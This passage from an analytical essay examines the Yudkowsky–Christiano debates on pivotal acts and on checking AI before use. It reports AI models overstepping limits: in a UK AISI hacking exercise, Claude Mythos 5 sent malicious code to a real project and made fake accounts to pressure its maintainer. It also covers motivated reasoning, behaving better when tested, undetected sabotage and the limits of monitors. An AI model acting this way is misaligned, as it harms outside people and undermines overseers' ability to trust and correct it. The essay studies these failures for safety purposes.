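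Yudkowsky answered that nuclear weapons had unusual features that made them controllable. Few countries could mine uranium, centrifuges were hard to build, and the great powers did not want more countries to have the bomb. Bombs also did not make their owners richer. More powerful AI produces more wealth, and nobody knows in advance at what level of power it becomes lethal, so its owners always have a reason to make it a little more powerful.

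Ngo cited an OpenAI estimate that better software had cut the computing needed for a fixed task 44-fold in seven years, halving it about every 15 months. Yudkowsky did concede that governments in control of all AI training chips could keep a certain kind of AGI locked up for seven years despite progress at that rate. This applied only to an AGI that nobody was tempted to make more powerful and whose danger point everyone knew. He also worried that a shift as large as the rise of deep learning would eventually force governments to control individual GPUs.

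Those are big conditions, but seven years is much longer than a two-year window, and the governments in this scenario could get it without a superhuman system, though they would need a way to check on each other. Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined the conversation, noted that the biological weapons treaty had no verification provisions and failed, while the nuclear and chemical agreements had them and worked.

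### Does it take deep thought?

Nate Soares of MIRI, who moderated the debates, thought the disagreement came down to two questions. One was how easily politics or unthreatening AI could end the acute risk period. The other was whether "deep generality" is a good concept, and whether AI that acquires it goes quickly from harmless to frightening.

In this debate, a shallow system has memorised a huge number of patterns and does well on problems that resemble them. A deep system has general methods of problem-solving, the kind people use to make tools, prove theorems and manipulate each other. Yudkowsky thinks that any task that could save the world requires deep methods, and that an AI that learns them for one purpose will have them for others. He doubts that a system able to invent a whole new technology would fail to notice that the world contains humans, or that it exists itself.

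Yudkowsky made an exception for mathematics. Ngo expected that an AI could become far better than people at proving theorems without having any goals about the outside world, and Yudkowsky thought this might be right. He could imagine a shallow system proving the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, through memory and search alone. He said he would turn to that line of research at once if a machine-readable proof could save the world, but he knew of no pivotal act that consists of proving theorems.

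He worried more about using AI for science than for mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof, but people have to understand and judge a scientific result. An AI scientist also has to model the real world to form hypotheses about it, and to plan experiments it has to search for actions whose results will distinguish between hypotheses. He considered analyzing data that someone else had collected more dangerous than mathematics but maybe less dangerous than active science.

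In the later conversation, Ngo predicted that shallow methods would be enough for mathematics, as they had been for Go, the board game that AI mastered in 2016, although AI would need some new techniques. Yudkowsky agreed that mathematics was shallower than science, but pointed out that AI had mastered Go and not yet mathematics. He was fairly sure that GPT-4 would not write sound, correct science papers, and his answer for GPT-5 was still "largely 'nope'". He considered whether anyone would manage it with shallow methods within five years, but suspected that by then the shallow pieces would have added up to something deep. He could not rule out an AI that did skilful science by having 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, but it would surprise him.

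Those five years have now passed. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 claim about how often prime numbers occur, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all 175,187 files himself and ran a second, independently written checker, which found no errors.

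On November 23, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) explains that computer scientists had treated this problem since the late 1970s as a warm-up for the famous P versus NP question. That question asks whether a computer that can quickly verify a proposed solution to a problem could also find one quickly.

Ngo was right that AI would reach superhuman mathematics without a catastrophe, but it is less clear that he was right about shallow methods. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) recalls the mathematician Terence Tao saying in March that a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects reports that the proof took months of expert-guided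 work and draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Alpöge says in his announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that he guided the work to the right setting and that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

In 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that a shallow system can be recognised by its failure on problems slightly outside its training data. Claude solved a problem that no one had been able to solve for 167 years, so by that test it looks deep. Its success could still owe a great deal to breadth and persistence, since it could draw on a whole field at once and write more Lean code than people probably ever have.

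Both answers are a problem for Yudkowsky's argument. If Claude is still shallow, then shallow methods can do much more than he expected. Ngo had argued in 2021 that AI's research ability was unlikely to stall in the narrow gap between dull and brilliant people, and Yudkowsky had suspected that shallow methods would stall below the dull ones. If Claude is deep, then a deep system is already in everyday use and has not tried to seize power. That would mean depth leads to disaster less directly than he feared, though it would not make Claude safe.

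Yudkowsky reads the proof as a warning. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, he says people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other mathematical result, as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. He compares the news to a private company announcing a million tons of 15% enriched uranium, which is not weapons-grade but suggests that the process could go further. He expects the methods to carry over to anything developers can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. But Williams also considers the possibility that this kind of intelligence does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

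The results do not settle whether AI could perform a pivotal act, because a pivotal act is very hard to test. A proof checker accepts or rejects each attempt, so a model can fail thousands of times without consequence. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at burning all GPUs, because people would notice. Neither proof required physical experiments or a contest with human opponents, so both are weak evidence about the science that worried him more. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has also not stopped any laboratory, which fits his earlier judgement that it would not be pivotal.

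Sceptics still have a point about creativity. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) reports that a fellow researcher told him AI cannot be truly creative because it has never come up with a question on a par with Riemann's. Häggström regards this as moving the goalposts, and it is if meant as a general dismissal of AI. But in 2021 Yudkowsky listed working out which questions to ask as one of the marks of deep thought, so it would be useful to know how well AI can do this beyond problems that people have already posed.

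### Useful before it is dangerous

In his reply to *AGI Ruin*, Christiano argues that AI will speed up research gradually, rather than being useless until it is lethal. It will start by suggesting ideas, finding problems with them and proposing changes. It will do all of this in a small way well before it can double the pace of AI research, and by then it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. In his view, long before one system can overpower humanity with a new technology, other systems will either have transformed human research or have killed people by more ordinary means.

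Christiano thinks training makes it unlikely that a dangerous system would hide its abilities until it was ready. Developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, which selects against any system that holds back. He therefore expects people to see AI invent something slightly less impressive before it can invent a decisive technology. He also expects the first large AI projects to look like ordinary research projects, in which systems learn many smaller tasks with quick feedback and then combine them. This is his answer to Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody can safely practise a pivotal act a million times.

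So far, events have followed Christiano's order. AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research when METR examined it, and METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. Snider (2026) makes a similar case from the Riemann proof in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, arguing that superhuman research arrived before broad autonomy in the real world and that people can leave Claude working unsupervised on their computers for weeks. If it can work through 175,000 files of proof, it might also be able to work through the billions of features inside a neural network.

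Snider's evidence about Claude's motives is weaker than his evidence about its ability. He relies partly on security measures that he expects would have stopped Claude if it had gone looking for someone else's solution, so a lack of incidents does not prove that Claude is trustworthy. One commenter asked him how research differs from autonomy in the real world, and the two are hard to distinguish when a system works on its own for weeks.

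Defenders of Yudkowsky's argument can accept this order of events and still argue that useful AI is not enough, because the same AI speeds up rival developers. Suppose that alignment needs 20 more years at the old pace, while a careless rival needs three years to build a lethal system. If AI doubles the speed of both, alignment takes ten years and the rival takes 18 months, so the rival still finishes first. Alignment research would have to speed up nearly seven times as much as the rival's work to finish at the same time. Even then, the solution would not protect anyone from a rival who chose not to use it.

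Christiano agrees that help from AI does not by itself solve the problem, since people who cannot solve alignment have no guarantee that their AI can. He denies only that self-improvement will quickly make AI lethal while safety research makes no progress. He also thinks the chance of restricting powerful computers through ordinary politics is higher than the chance Yudkowsky gives the world of surviving. If he is right, Yudkowsky's pessimism is a reason to try politics before a pivotal act.

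But the two kinds of research may not speed up equally. A developer can measure whether a new training method makes a model more capable, and by Yudkowsky's account AI should now become very good at exactly that kind of work. It is much harder to measure whether a method would keep a superhuman system from turning on its makers. Another commenter on Snider's post suspected that robust alignment might be far harder than the Riemann hypothesis, or might not exist at all. In that case, AI that can prove great theorems would still help developers build stronger AI but might do very little to make it safe. Christiano is more hopeful because he thinks checking research is much easier than producing it in almost every field, and he sees no good reason for alignment to be an exception.

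## Why could the system not be checked before it is used?

A developer whose system could stop every rival would want to know what that system was going to do before letting it act. Nate Soares asks what would justify the confidence of a developer who is about to launch an AGI and thinks it at least 50% likely to perform a pivotal act and end the acute risk period well. He is not asking for proof, which he says would be crazy to demand.

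Soares sorts the existing answers into three rough groups. Some would rely on the system's plan, because they have read it and found it sound. Others would rely on its goals, because they understand its thinking well enough to know that it never considered harming anyone. The rest would rely on its track record, because it has done many similar tasks without trouble. Soares expects all three to fail for a pivotal act, though he is least sure about the answer based on goals.

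### Why nobody can rehearse the act

Much of the difficulty comes from what Yudkowsky calls the "first critical try" in point 3 of *AGI Ruin*, which is the first time a system runs at a dangerous level of intelligence. In his view, a system is already dangerous once it could take over enough computers to build something smarter than itself, or manipulate the people who read its output. A full-strength trial run before the pivotal act could therefore be the critical try, because a misaligned system could act during the trial.

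Yudkowsky does not think the problem is insoluble. He expects that if the world could go back four years after every failure, researchers would find out within a century which ideas work.

According to point 9, even an aligned system would be able to kill everyone while it performed the pivotal act, and only its design would keep it from doing so. He compares it to a nuclear reactor core, which melts down unless someone actively maintains the properties that keep it stable.

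Points 10 and 11 are about training, in which developers run a system, score what it does and adjust it. They cannot do this with actions that would kill them, so they have to train the system where failure is harmless and hope that its good behaviour carries over to where failure is fatal. They also cannot keep the system close to tasks it has practised if they want it to build nanotechnology, because nobody can afford a million practice attempts at that. A system that succeeds must be using its abilities far outside its training, so its good behaviour has to carry over just as far.

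Yudkowsky expects a system's abilities to carry over to new situations better than the goals its developers intended. Training can correct false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but it can't correct a goal that fits every training task and differs from the intended one only in other situations, because that goal produces no errors during training.

Points 12 to 14 concern faults that appear late. A smarter system has more options, so new faults can appear, and faults that developers thought they had removed can return. One such fault is behaving well in order to deceive the developers. Lacking better information, Yudkowsky guesses that this fault would be about the middle one to appear. If so, about half of the faults would first appear in a system that might already be deceiving its developers.

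Other faults may appear only when the system has a real opportunity to do harm. A bank clerk who has never had the key to the vault has not shown that he would leave the money alone. Similarly, an AI that has never been able to overpower its makers has not shown that it would refrain if it could.

### What earlier failures can teach

Christiano agrees that the first critical try has to succeed. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he complains that Yudkowsky often moves from this to the much stronger claim that people cannot learn about alignment from earlier failures. Researchers already have toy models of alignment failures, theoretical questions they cannot answer, and standards for understanding AI systems that they cannot yet meet. Christiano expects them to learn a lot from working on these by trial and error.

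He also answers the point about deception by arguing that researchers can study it early, in weak systems. If they fail to solve it, the later faults hardly matter, because deception alone would be fatal. If they solve it, they can see the later faults and study those too. The order in which faults appear therefore has little effect on the overall chance of success.

This answer assumes that a solution found in a weak system still works in a strong one, which Yudkowsky doubts. Christiano replies that no foreseeable way of building AI involves a sudden leap from low to high intelligence, because developers keep training the system as its abilities grow.

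They also disagree about the best analogy. Yudkowsky points out that natural selection optimised humans for having descendants, and humans then invented contraception. Christiano prefers animal breeding, because breeders choose what they select for. If someone bred humans to be friendly and willing to accept correction, he thinks they would quite likely stay that way across the present range of human ability. If the smartest of these friendly humans ran the programme, he would expect it to break down only far beyond that range.

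Small steps in ability help most if the developer also hands over power in small steps. A pivotal act is by design a very large step in power, so Christiano's reply supports gradual alternatives more than it supports launching. Soares's pessimism also depends on how large the step in power is. He assumes that an early AGI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, and admits that he has no concrete picture of a smoother transition or of where a developer's confidence would come from during it.

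Recent work supports Christiano's view that early failures are informative. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026) describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

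This applies to a pivotal act only if developers can measure the relevant failure in advance. Nobody has a way to measure what a system would do if it really could overpower everyone. A fix that works in a small model might also fail in a far more capable one.

Christiano worries that companies could build AGI without learning from earlier failures. Engineers usually have to fix a fault because their product fails otherwise, but an AI product can be valuable while alignment remains unsolved. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions, though not much harder scientifically.

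### Checking the plan

Soares gives two reasons why a developer could not ensure safety by reading the system's proposed plan and carrying it out only if it looked safe. First, the plan might be an enormous string of instructions for making DNA. Experts could decode it and see that it seems to describe a protein factory, but they would struggle to confirm that it did nothing else. Second, the plan might be to build a laboratory, run experiments and decide what to do after seeing the results. Approving that plan would mean trusting every later decision, so the developer would still have to judge the system's goals.

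Yudkowsky compares a person reading a superhuman AI's plan to someone in the thirteenth century looking at a correct design for an air conditioner. Even with the full design, that person could not foresee that cold air would come out, because they don't know the physics involved. In his view, if people can foresee every effect of an AI's plan, the AI is much weaker than they are in that field. He therefore regards a plan that people can check and that would also save the world as another kind of weak pivotal act, and he thinks no such plan exists.

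Christiano calls this "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", since he thinks work in nearly every field is much easier to check than to produce. A Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be an example, because a computer could check every step.

The proof checker Lean checks a proof against an exact statement of the theorem, but nobody has written an exact statement of what it would mean to stop every dangerous AI project without harming anyone. Reviewers in most fields assume that the author is honest and look for mistakes. With an unverified system, they would have to look for deliberate traps set by something more capable than they are.

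A developer could reject every plan it did not fully understand and ask for a more transparent one. This should make the process safer, but it would use up time and might never produce a plan strong enough to stop anyone.

Christiano mostly wants AI to contribute alignment research, so it matters how well people and AI systems can judge such research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Wang reran the test in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026), and two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

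A model that guessed on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% 19 times out of 20, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from luck. The human result is not very reassuring either, because people missed the experts' label on almost a quarter of the pairs.

These results do not refute Christiano, because judging a proposal is harder than checking a finished result. But a pivotal plan is more like a proposal, since the developer has to judge it before anyone has carried it out.

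### Checking its conduct so far

If a system has a 1% chance of misbehaving on each run, it has only about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without misbehaving. After 300 clean runs, a developer can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%, but only for runs of the same kind, and the pivotal act is a different kind. Soares says he cannot think of a pivotal act with safe equivalents that a developer could practise on. He also expects that a system smart enough to perform one could tell practice from the real act.

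Christiano partly agrees that, at some level of ability, systems with very different motivations would all behave well in training to keep their influence over the world.

The best recent evidence about how AI models behave comes from a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. On July 28, 2026, AISI noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. According to its *Incident Report*, it had run the exercise 122 times with several models, and in ten of those runs an AI agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine such runs to its model Claude Mythos 5, which made 43 runs in total.

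In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. The testers had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off some safety filters, so the rates measured in this testing do not apply to ordinary use. Still, Anthropic had already released the model in June, after running its own checks.

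In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the worst case in a simulation. During long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its progress and continues from it. The researchers edited the summary, adding up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the internet was real. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification. In separate trials, they stopped and asked the model directly about the situation.

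With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But with all 16, it still continued the attack in each of the 25 replays. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25.

All of the six other models in the main comparison except Claude Opus 5.5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause harm. The result depends somewhat on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what the models said and what they did in three models.

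Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for continuing. For example, it often took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was not a real person, although many real programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed favoured a conclusion that let the model continue, which they call motivated reasoning. They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them finish a task, but they don't have enough information about the training to confirm this.

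This gap matters for Soares's question because a developer that interviewed such a system before launch could get sensible answers and still learn little about what it would do partway through a long, difficult task.

The researchers built 100 other simulated scenarios, ran eight models through each one several times, and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

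| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason in its reasoning for not completing an attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
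| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both have perfect scores, but apparently for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly found the attack impractical, but OpenAI's two later, more capable models attempted it. This is a small example of Yudkowsky's warning that a fault can stay hidden until a system is capable enough to show it.

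Anthropic's newer models did much better, which suggests that developers can fix a fault like this once they know about it. But the newer models were also much better at recognising the test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, though it identified the test's purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. Its successors considered the possibility far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say with confidence how much of the improvement is better alignment and how much is the models behaving better when observed.

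Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it received were fabricated, so it may have thought its attacks could not hurt anyone. But a developer cannot dismiss bad behaviour just because a model says nothing is real. Mythos 5 said this about a real maintainer, and OpenAI found signs of the same belief in 0.76% of the ordinary internal use it examined.

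The study covers hacking exercises, in which the models seemed to be trying too hard to finish an assigned task and showed no sign of seeking power. This fault is different from secretly plotting against humanity, but it is still alarming here because a pivotal act would be a long and difficult task in which the developer told the system to override some people's wishes but respect certain limits.

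Tests for plotting have gone better. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four leading models, working as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory, would sabotage safety research, and found no confirmed case. In its summary, UK AISI calls this encouraging but warns that a sophisticated model might sabotage research only when confident of success, and that the method might miss this.

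A toy calculation shows how much that could matter. Suppose there is an even chance that a system is misaligned. An aligned system passes every test, and a misaligned one passes each test 80% of the time. After 20 clean tests, the chance of misalignment falls to about 1%. Now suppose one in five misaligned systems recognises every test and behaves well in it. The chance of misalignment after 20 clean tests is then 17%, and more tests would barely lower it. If four in five misaligned systems do this, the chance never falls below 44%. Nobody knows the true fraction, but it would probably rise as systems became more capable.

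A system that nobody can check may still be aligned. Rohin Shah, one of Yudkowsky's opponents in the 2021 debates, described a future in which people build very capable systems without strong reason for confidence, and survive because the systems happen not to pursue their goals ruthlessly. He put the chance of doom in that scenario at perhaps 30%, though he called the number very unstable. He also agreed that nobody had a plan that deserved confidence.

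The record of a system's conduct can also be incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three. The fourth happened in January, but the company found it only in August, in transcripts the scan had missed. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Such a search is useful after a limited accident, but after a failed pivotal act there might be nobody left to do it.

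### Checking its goals

If a system may be behaving well only because it is being watched, researchers could try to look inside it. Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network is computing by studying its internal activity. Soares thinks this is the least hopeless way to answer his question, but he doubts it will work in time, because developers train modern systems instead of designing them and understand very little of their thinking.

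Yudkowsky adds that if a careful laboratory discovers that its medium-strength system is planning to kill everyone, it still does not know how to build a stronger system without such plans. A less careful laboratory could go ahead anyway. This is a good objection to treating interpretability as a complete solution. But a tool that could reliably detect such plans would be extremely valuable as a check before launch, because the developer would know not to proceed.

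Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is unreasonably pessimistic about the field and not very familiar with it, but agrees that the problem looks hard and that many people are too optimistic.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team is shifting from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that can pay off within 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already uses tools that do this as a basis for monitors in its production systems. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

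An imperfect tool can still catch some misaligned systems that pass behavioral tests. In the toy calculation, 17% of the systems that passed every test were misaligned. If a tool caught half of those with no false alarms, the figure would fall to about 9%. Whether 9% is low enough depends on the default risk.

For everyday products, a tool like this can be one safeguard among several, and people can correct what it misses. A pivotal act would depend on the tool much more, because the other safeguards may not be able to stop a system strong enough to overcome everyone who might oppose it.

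### Safe because it is weak

Developers already have to argue that their systems are safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the most detailed attempts. An outside explainer, *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, notes that Anthropic presents its case on misalignment more formally than its cases on automated research or on biological and chemical weapons.

Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little expected harm, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model. It supports the last claim with experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, an analysis of its actual training, and direct assessments of the models. If it had missed such misalignment, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat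 likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. Abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger, models might detect tests more often than the company believes, and they might hide more of their abilities. *AGI Ruin* raises similar worries, but Yudkowsky treats them as nearly decisive, while Anthropic treats them as limits on its argument.

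Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models had limited abilities. They found its safeguards and alignment training less persuasive. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version.

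The three reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR had much more non-public data for its later review of the section on automated research.

The reviewers called the risk low mainly because the model's abilities were limited, and of all these findings, that one applies least to a pivotal act. A model with limited abilities can be misaligned without causing a catastrophe. By Yudkowsky's argument, a system strong enough to stop every rival cannot be limited in this way, so its developer would need the confidence in alignment that the reviewers did not find.

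A developer that relies on its system's weakness also has to know how weak the system is, and this is becoming difficult. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. Other evidence still led METR to think that the model probably could not reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. If this continues, a developer might start the first critical try believing it to be a routine trial, because it does not realise that its system has become dangerous.

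## How does a high estimate of default risk change what looks acceptable?

A developer that cannot check its system might still use it because it thinks refraining would be more dangerous. This is the fourth premise of the argument for acting, and it depends on comparing two probabilities.

### The threshold

Let D be the default risk, the chance of catastrophe if the developer refrains and takes the best alternative. Let r be the chance that the act itself causes a catastrophe, and s the chance that it ends the danger. Otherwise nothing changes, and the world faces the default risk as before. (Real attempts could also end somewhere between success and catastrophe, but this simple version is enough to show how the argument works.)

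If the developer refrains, the chance of catastrophe is D. If it acts, the chance is r + (1 − r − s)D. The second number is smaller than the first when

r/s < D/(1 − D).

The act makes things worse only if it destroys a world that would otherwise have survived, which has probability r(1 − D). It makes things better only if it saves a world that would otherwise have ended, which has probability sD. For a given r, the first probability falls as the developer's estimate of D rises, so the developer thinks it has less to lose by acting.

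Take an act with a 50% chance of destroying the world and a 5% chance of saving it, so that r/s is 10.

| Default risk | Highest acceptable r/s | Total risk if the developer acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 99 | 94.55% |
| 95% | 19 | 92.75% |
| 90% | 9 | 90.5% |
| 80% | 4 | 86% |
| 50% | 1 | 72.5% |
| 10% | 1/9 | 54.5% |

At a default risk of 95%, this terrible act looks justified because it lowers the total risk to 92.75%. At a default risk of 50%, it raises the total to 72.5%. Acting and not acting are equally risky when the default risk is about 91%.

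The limit also rises steeply as the estimate of default risk nears certainty. A developer that raises its estimate from 95% to 99% can accept an act about five times as dangerous for the same chance of success. It is hard to imagine evidence that would distinguish these two estimates for an unprecedented event.

### The odds Yudkowsky would take

In the preamble to *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that he would accept a powerful AGI carrying out a pivotal engineering task if the chance of it killing over a billion people were below 50%.

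This is stricter than the formula requires of someone as pessimistic as he is, though it sounds reckless. If an act must either succeed or cause a catastrophe, r and s add up to 100%, and the rule is that r must be lower than D. Someone who puts D at 95% could then accept a 90% risk from the act, while even a risk near 50% would be far too high for someone who puts D at 10%.

Yudkowsky offers the figure mainly to correct readers who think he demands a proof of safety or perfect agreement with human values. He asks only for a significant chance that anyone survives. He adds that a developer who got the risk below near-certainty could probably get it under 5% with only slightly more effort.

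If he is right about that, a 50% gamble should rarely be the best option available. A developer that honestly estimated its own risk at 50% would have a strong reason to keep working instead of deploying, unless it was about to run out of time.

### If alignment is hard, it is hard for everyone

If the default risk is 95%, then 50% is an optimistic estimate of the risk from the act, even though it looks high. Yudkowsky argues that rivals are so dangerous mainly because nobody knows how to align a superhuman system, and that includes the first developer. Evidence that alignment is hard should therefore raise both the default risk (D) and the risk from the act (r), and lower the act's chance of success (s). If r is 98% and s is 1%, their ratio is 98, and acting raises the total risk from 95% to almost 99%.

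In the extreme case, every developer uses the same method, which is lethal either for all of them or for none. If misalignment is the only danger, acting is then never better than refraining, because refraining leads to catastrophe only if the method is lethal and someone else runs it, and in that case acting would have led to catastrophe too.

To prefer acting, then, the developer needs a reason to think its system is safer than the ones its rivals would build. It might have a better method, have used its lead to test more thoroughly, or fear that a rival would deliberately misuse an aligned system. A high D does not provide any of these reasons. Several companies could each believe they were the most careful, but at most one would be right.

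### What the developer could do instead

The best alternative may be much less dangerous than doing nothing. Suppose that doing nothing carries a 95% risk and serious efforts at coordination would lower it to 80%. The limit on r/s then falls from 19 to 4. The act with a ratio of 10 now fails the test, because its total risk is 86%, compared with 80% for coordination.

Coordination would not have to be that promising. If a political effort had a 5% chance of removing the danger completely, and no effect otherwise, D would fall from 95% to 90.25%, which is just enough to make the act a mistake.

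This makes Christiano's objection about politics important. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he argues that preferring a pivotal act to ordinary influence on policy requires "extreme confidence about details of the policy situation". He allows that someone who knew far more about government than he does might justify such confidence, but he does not think Yudkowsky has that knowledge. Christiano agrees that strong restrictions on computing would be a historically unusual success, but he believes they are more likely than survival is by Yudkowsky's estimate. If he is right about the size of that gap, and the restrictions would work, Yudkowsky's estimate of default risk is too high.

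Christiano also thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world covertly, and how forcefully governments would respond. That would make s smaller. His two corrections reinforce each other because one lowers the limit and the other raises the ratio that has to stay below it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Blocking one release is far easier than stopping every dangerous project, so this forecast only weakly supports Christiano. But it is hard to reconcile with extreme confidence that politics will fail.

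This objection could still fail if time is short, because a slow political process can do less to reduce a nearer danger. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, September 2026) reports that Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

The best alternative might also be to perform the same act later. D is the risk of never acting, whereas a short delay adds only the risk that accumulates during it. In the toy model of accumulating rivals, with a 10% yearly risk per rival, the first six months carry a risk of about 3%. Suppose the act would either succeed or cause a catastrophe, and six months of extra work would lower r from 50% to 40%. Waiting gives a total risk of about 42%, compared with 50% for acting now, so the developer should wait even if D is 95%.

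If each rival's yearly rate is ten times higher, the same six months carry a 27% risk and the total risk after waiting is 56%, so acting immediately is better. Even at that rate, the first month carries a risk of less than 1%, so a high default risk alone does not show that a developer has no time for another test.

### How high is the default risk?

Published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from a small fraction of 1% to near-certainty. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe by 2100 in which more than 10% of the people alive die within a five-year period. The median expert gave 2% if progress is slow and AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and 10% if progress is rapid and AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The rapid scenario is closer to the situation of a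 developer considering a pivotal act.

An older survey gives similar numbers. AI Impacts' 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers found a median estimate of 5% for the chance of something like human extinction, and 10% on one version of the question, according to the *FAQ* on its method.

Individuals differ far more than these medians do. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects estimates including 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, gave no number but called doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

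Careless guessing does not seem to fully explain the disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters and domain experts who disagreed about the danger. The worried experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly forecasters with strong records, put it at 0.12%.

The table below treats each estimate as if it were the default risk.

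| Who | Estimate | Event | Highest acceptable r/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptical forecasters, 2023 | 0.12% | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.0012 |
| Median expert, slow progress, 2026 | 2% | More than 10% of people die, by 2100 | 0.02 |
| Median AI researcher, 2023 | 5% | Extinction or similar | 0.05 |
| Median expert, rapid progress, 2026 | 10% | More than 10% of people die, by 2100 | 0.11 |
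| Worried experts, 2023 | 20% | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.25 |
| Amodei | 10–25% | Catastrophic outcome | 0.11–0.33 |
| Yampolskiy | 99.99% | "Doom" | 9,999 |

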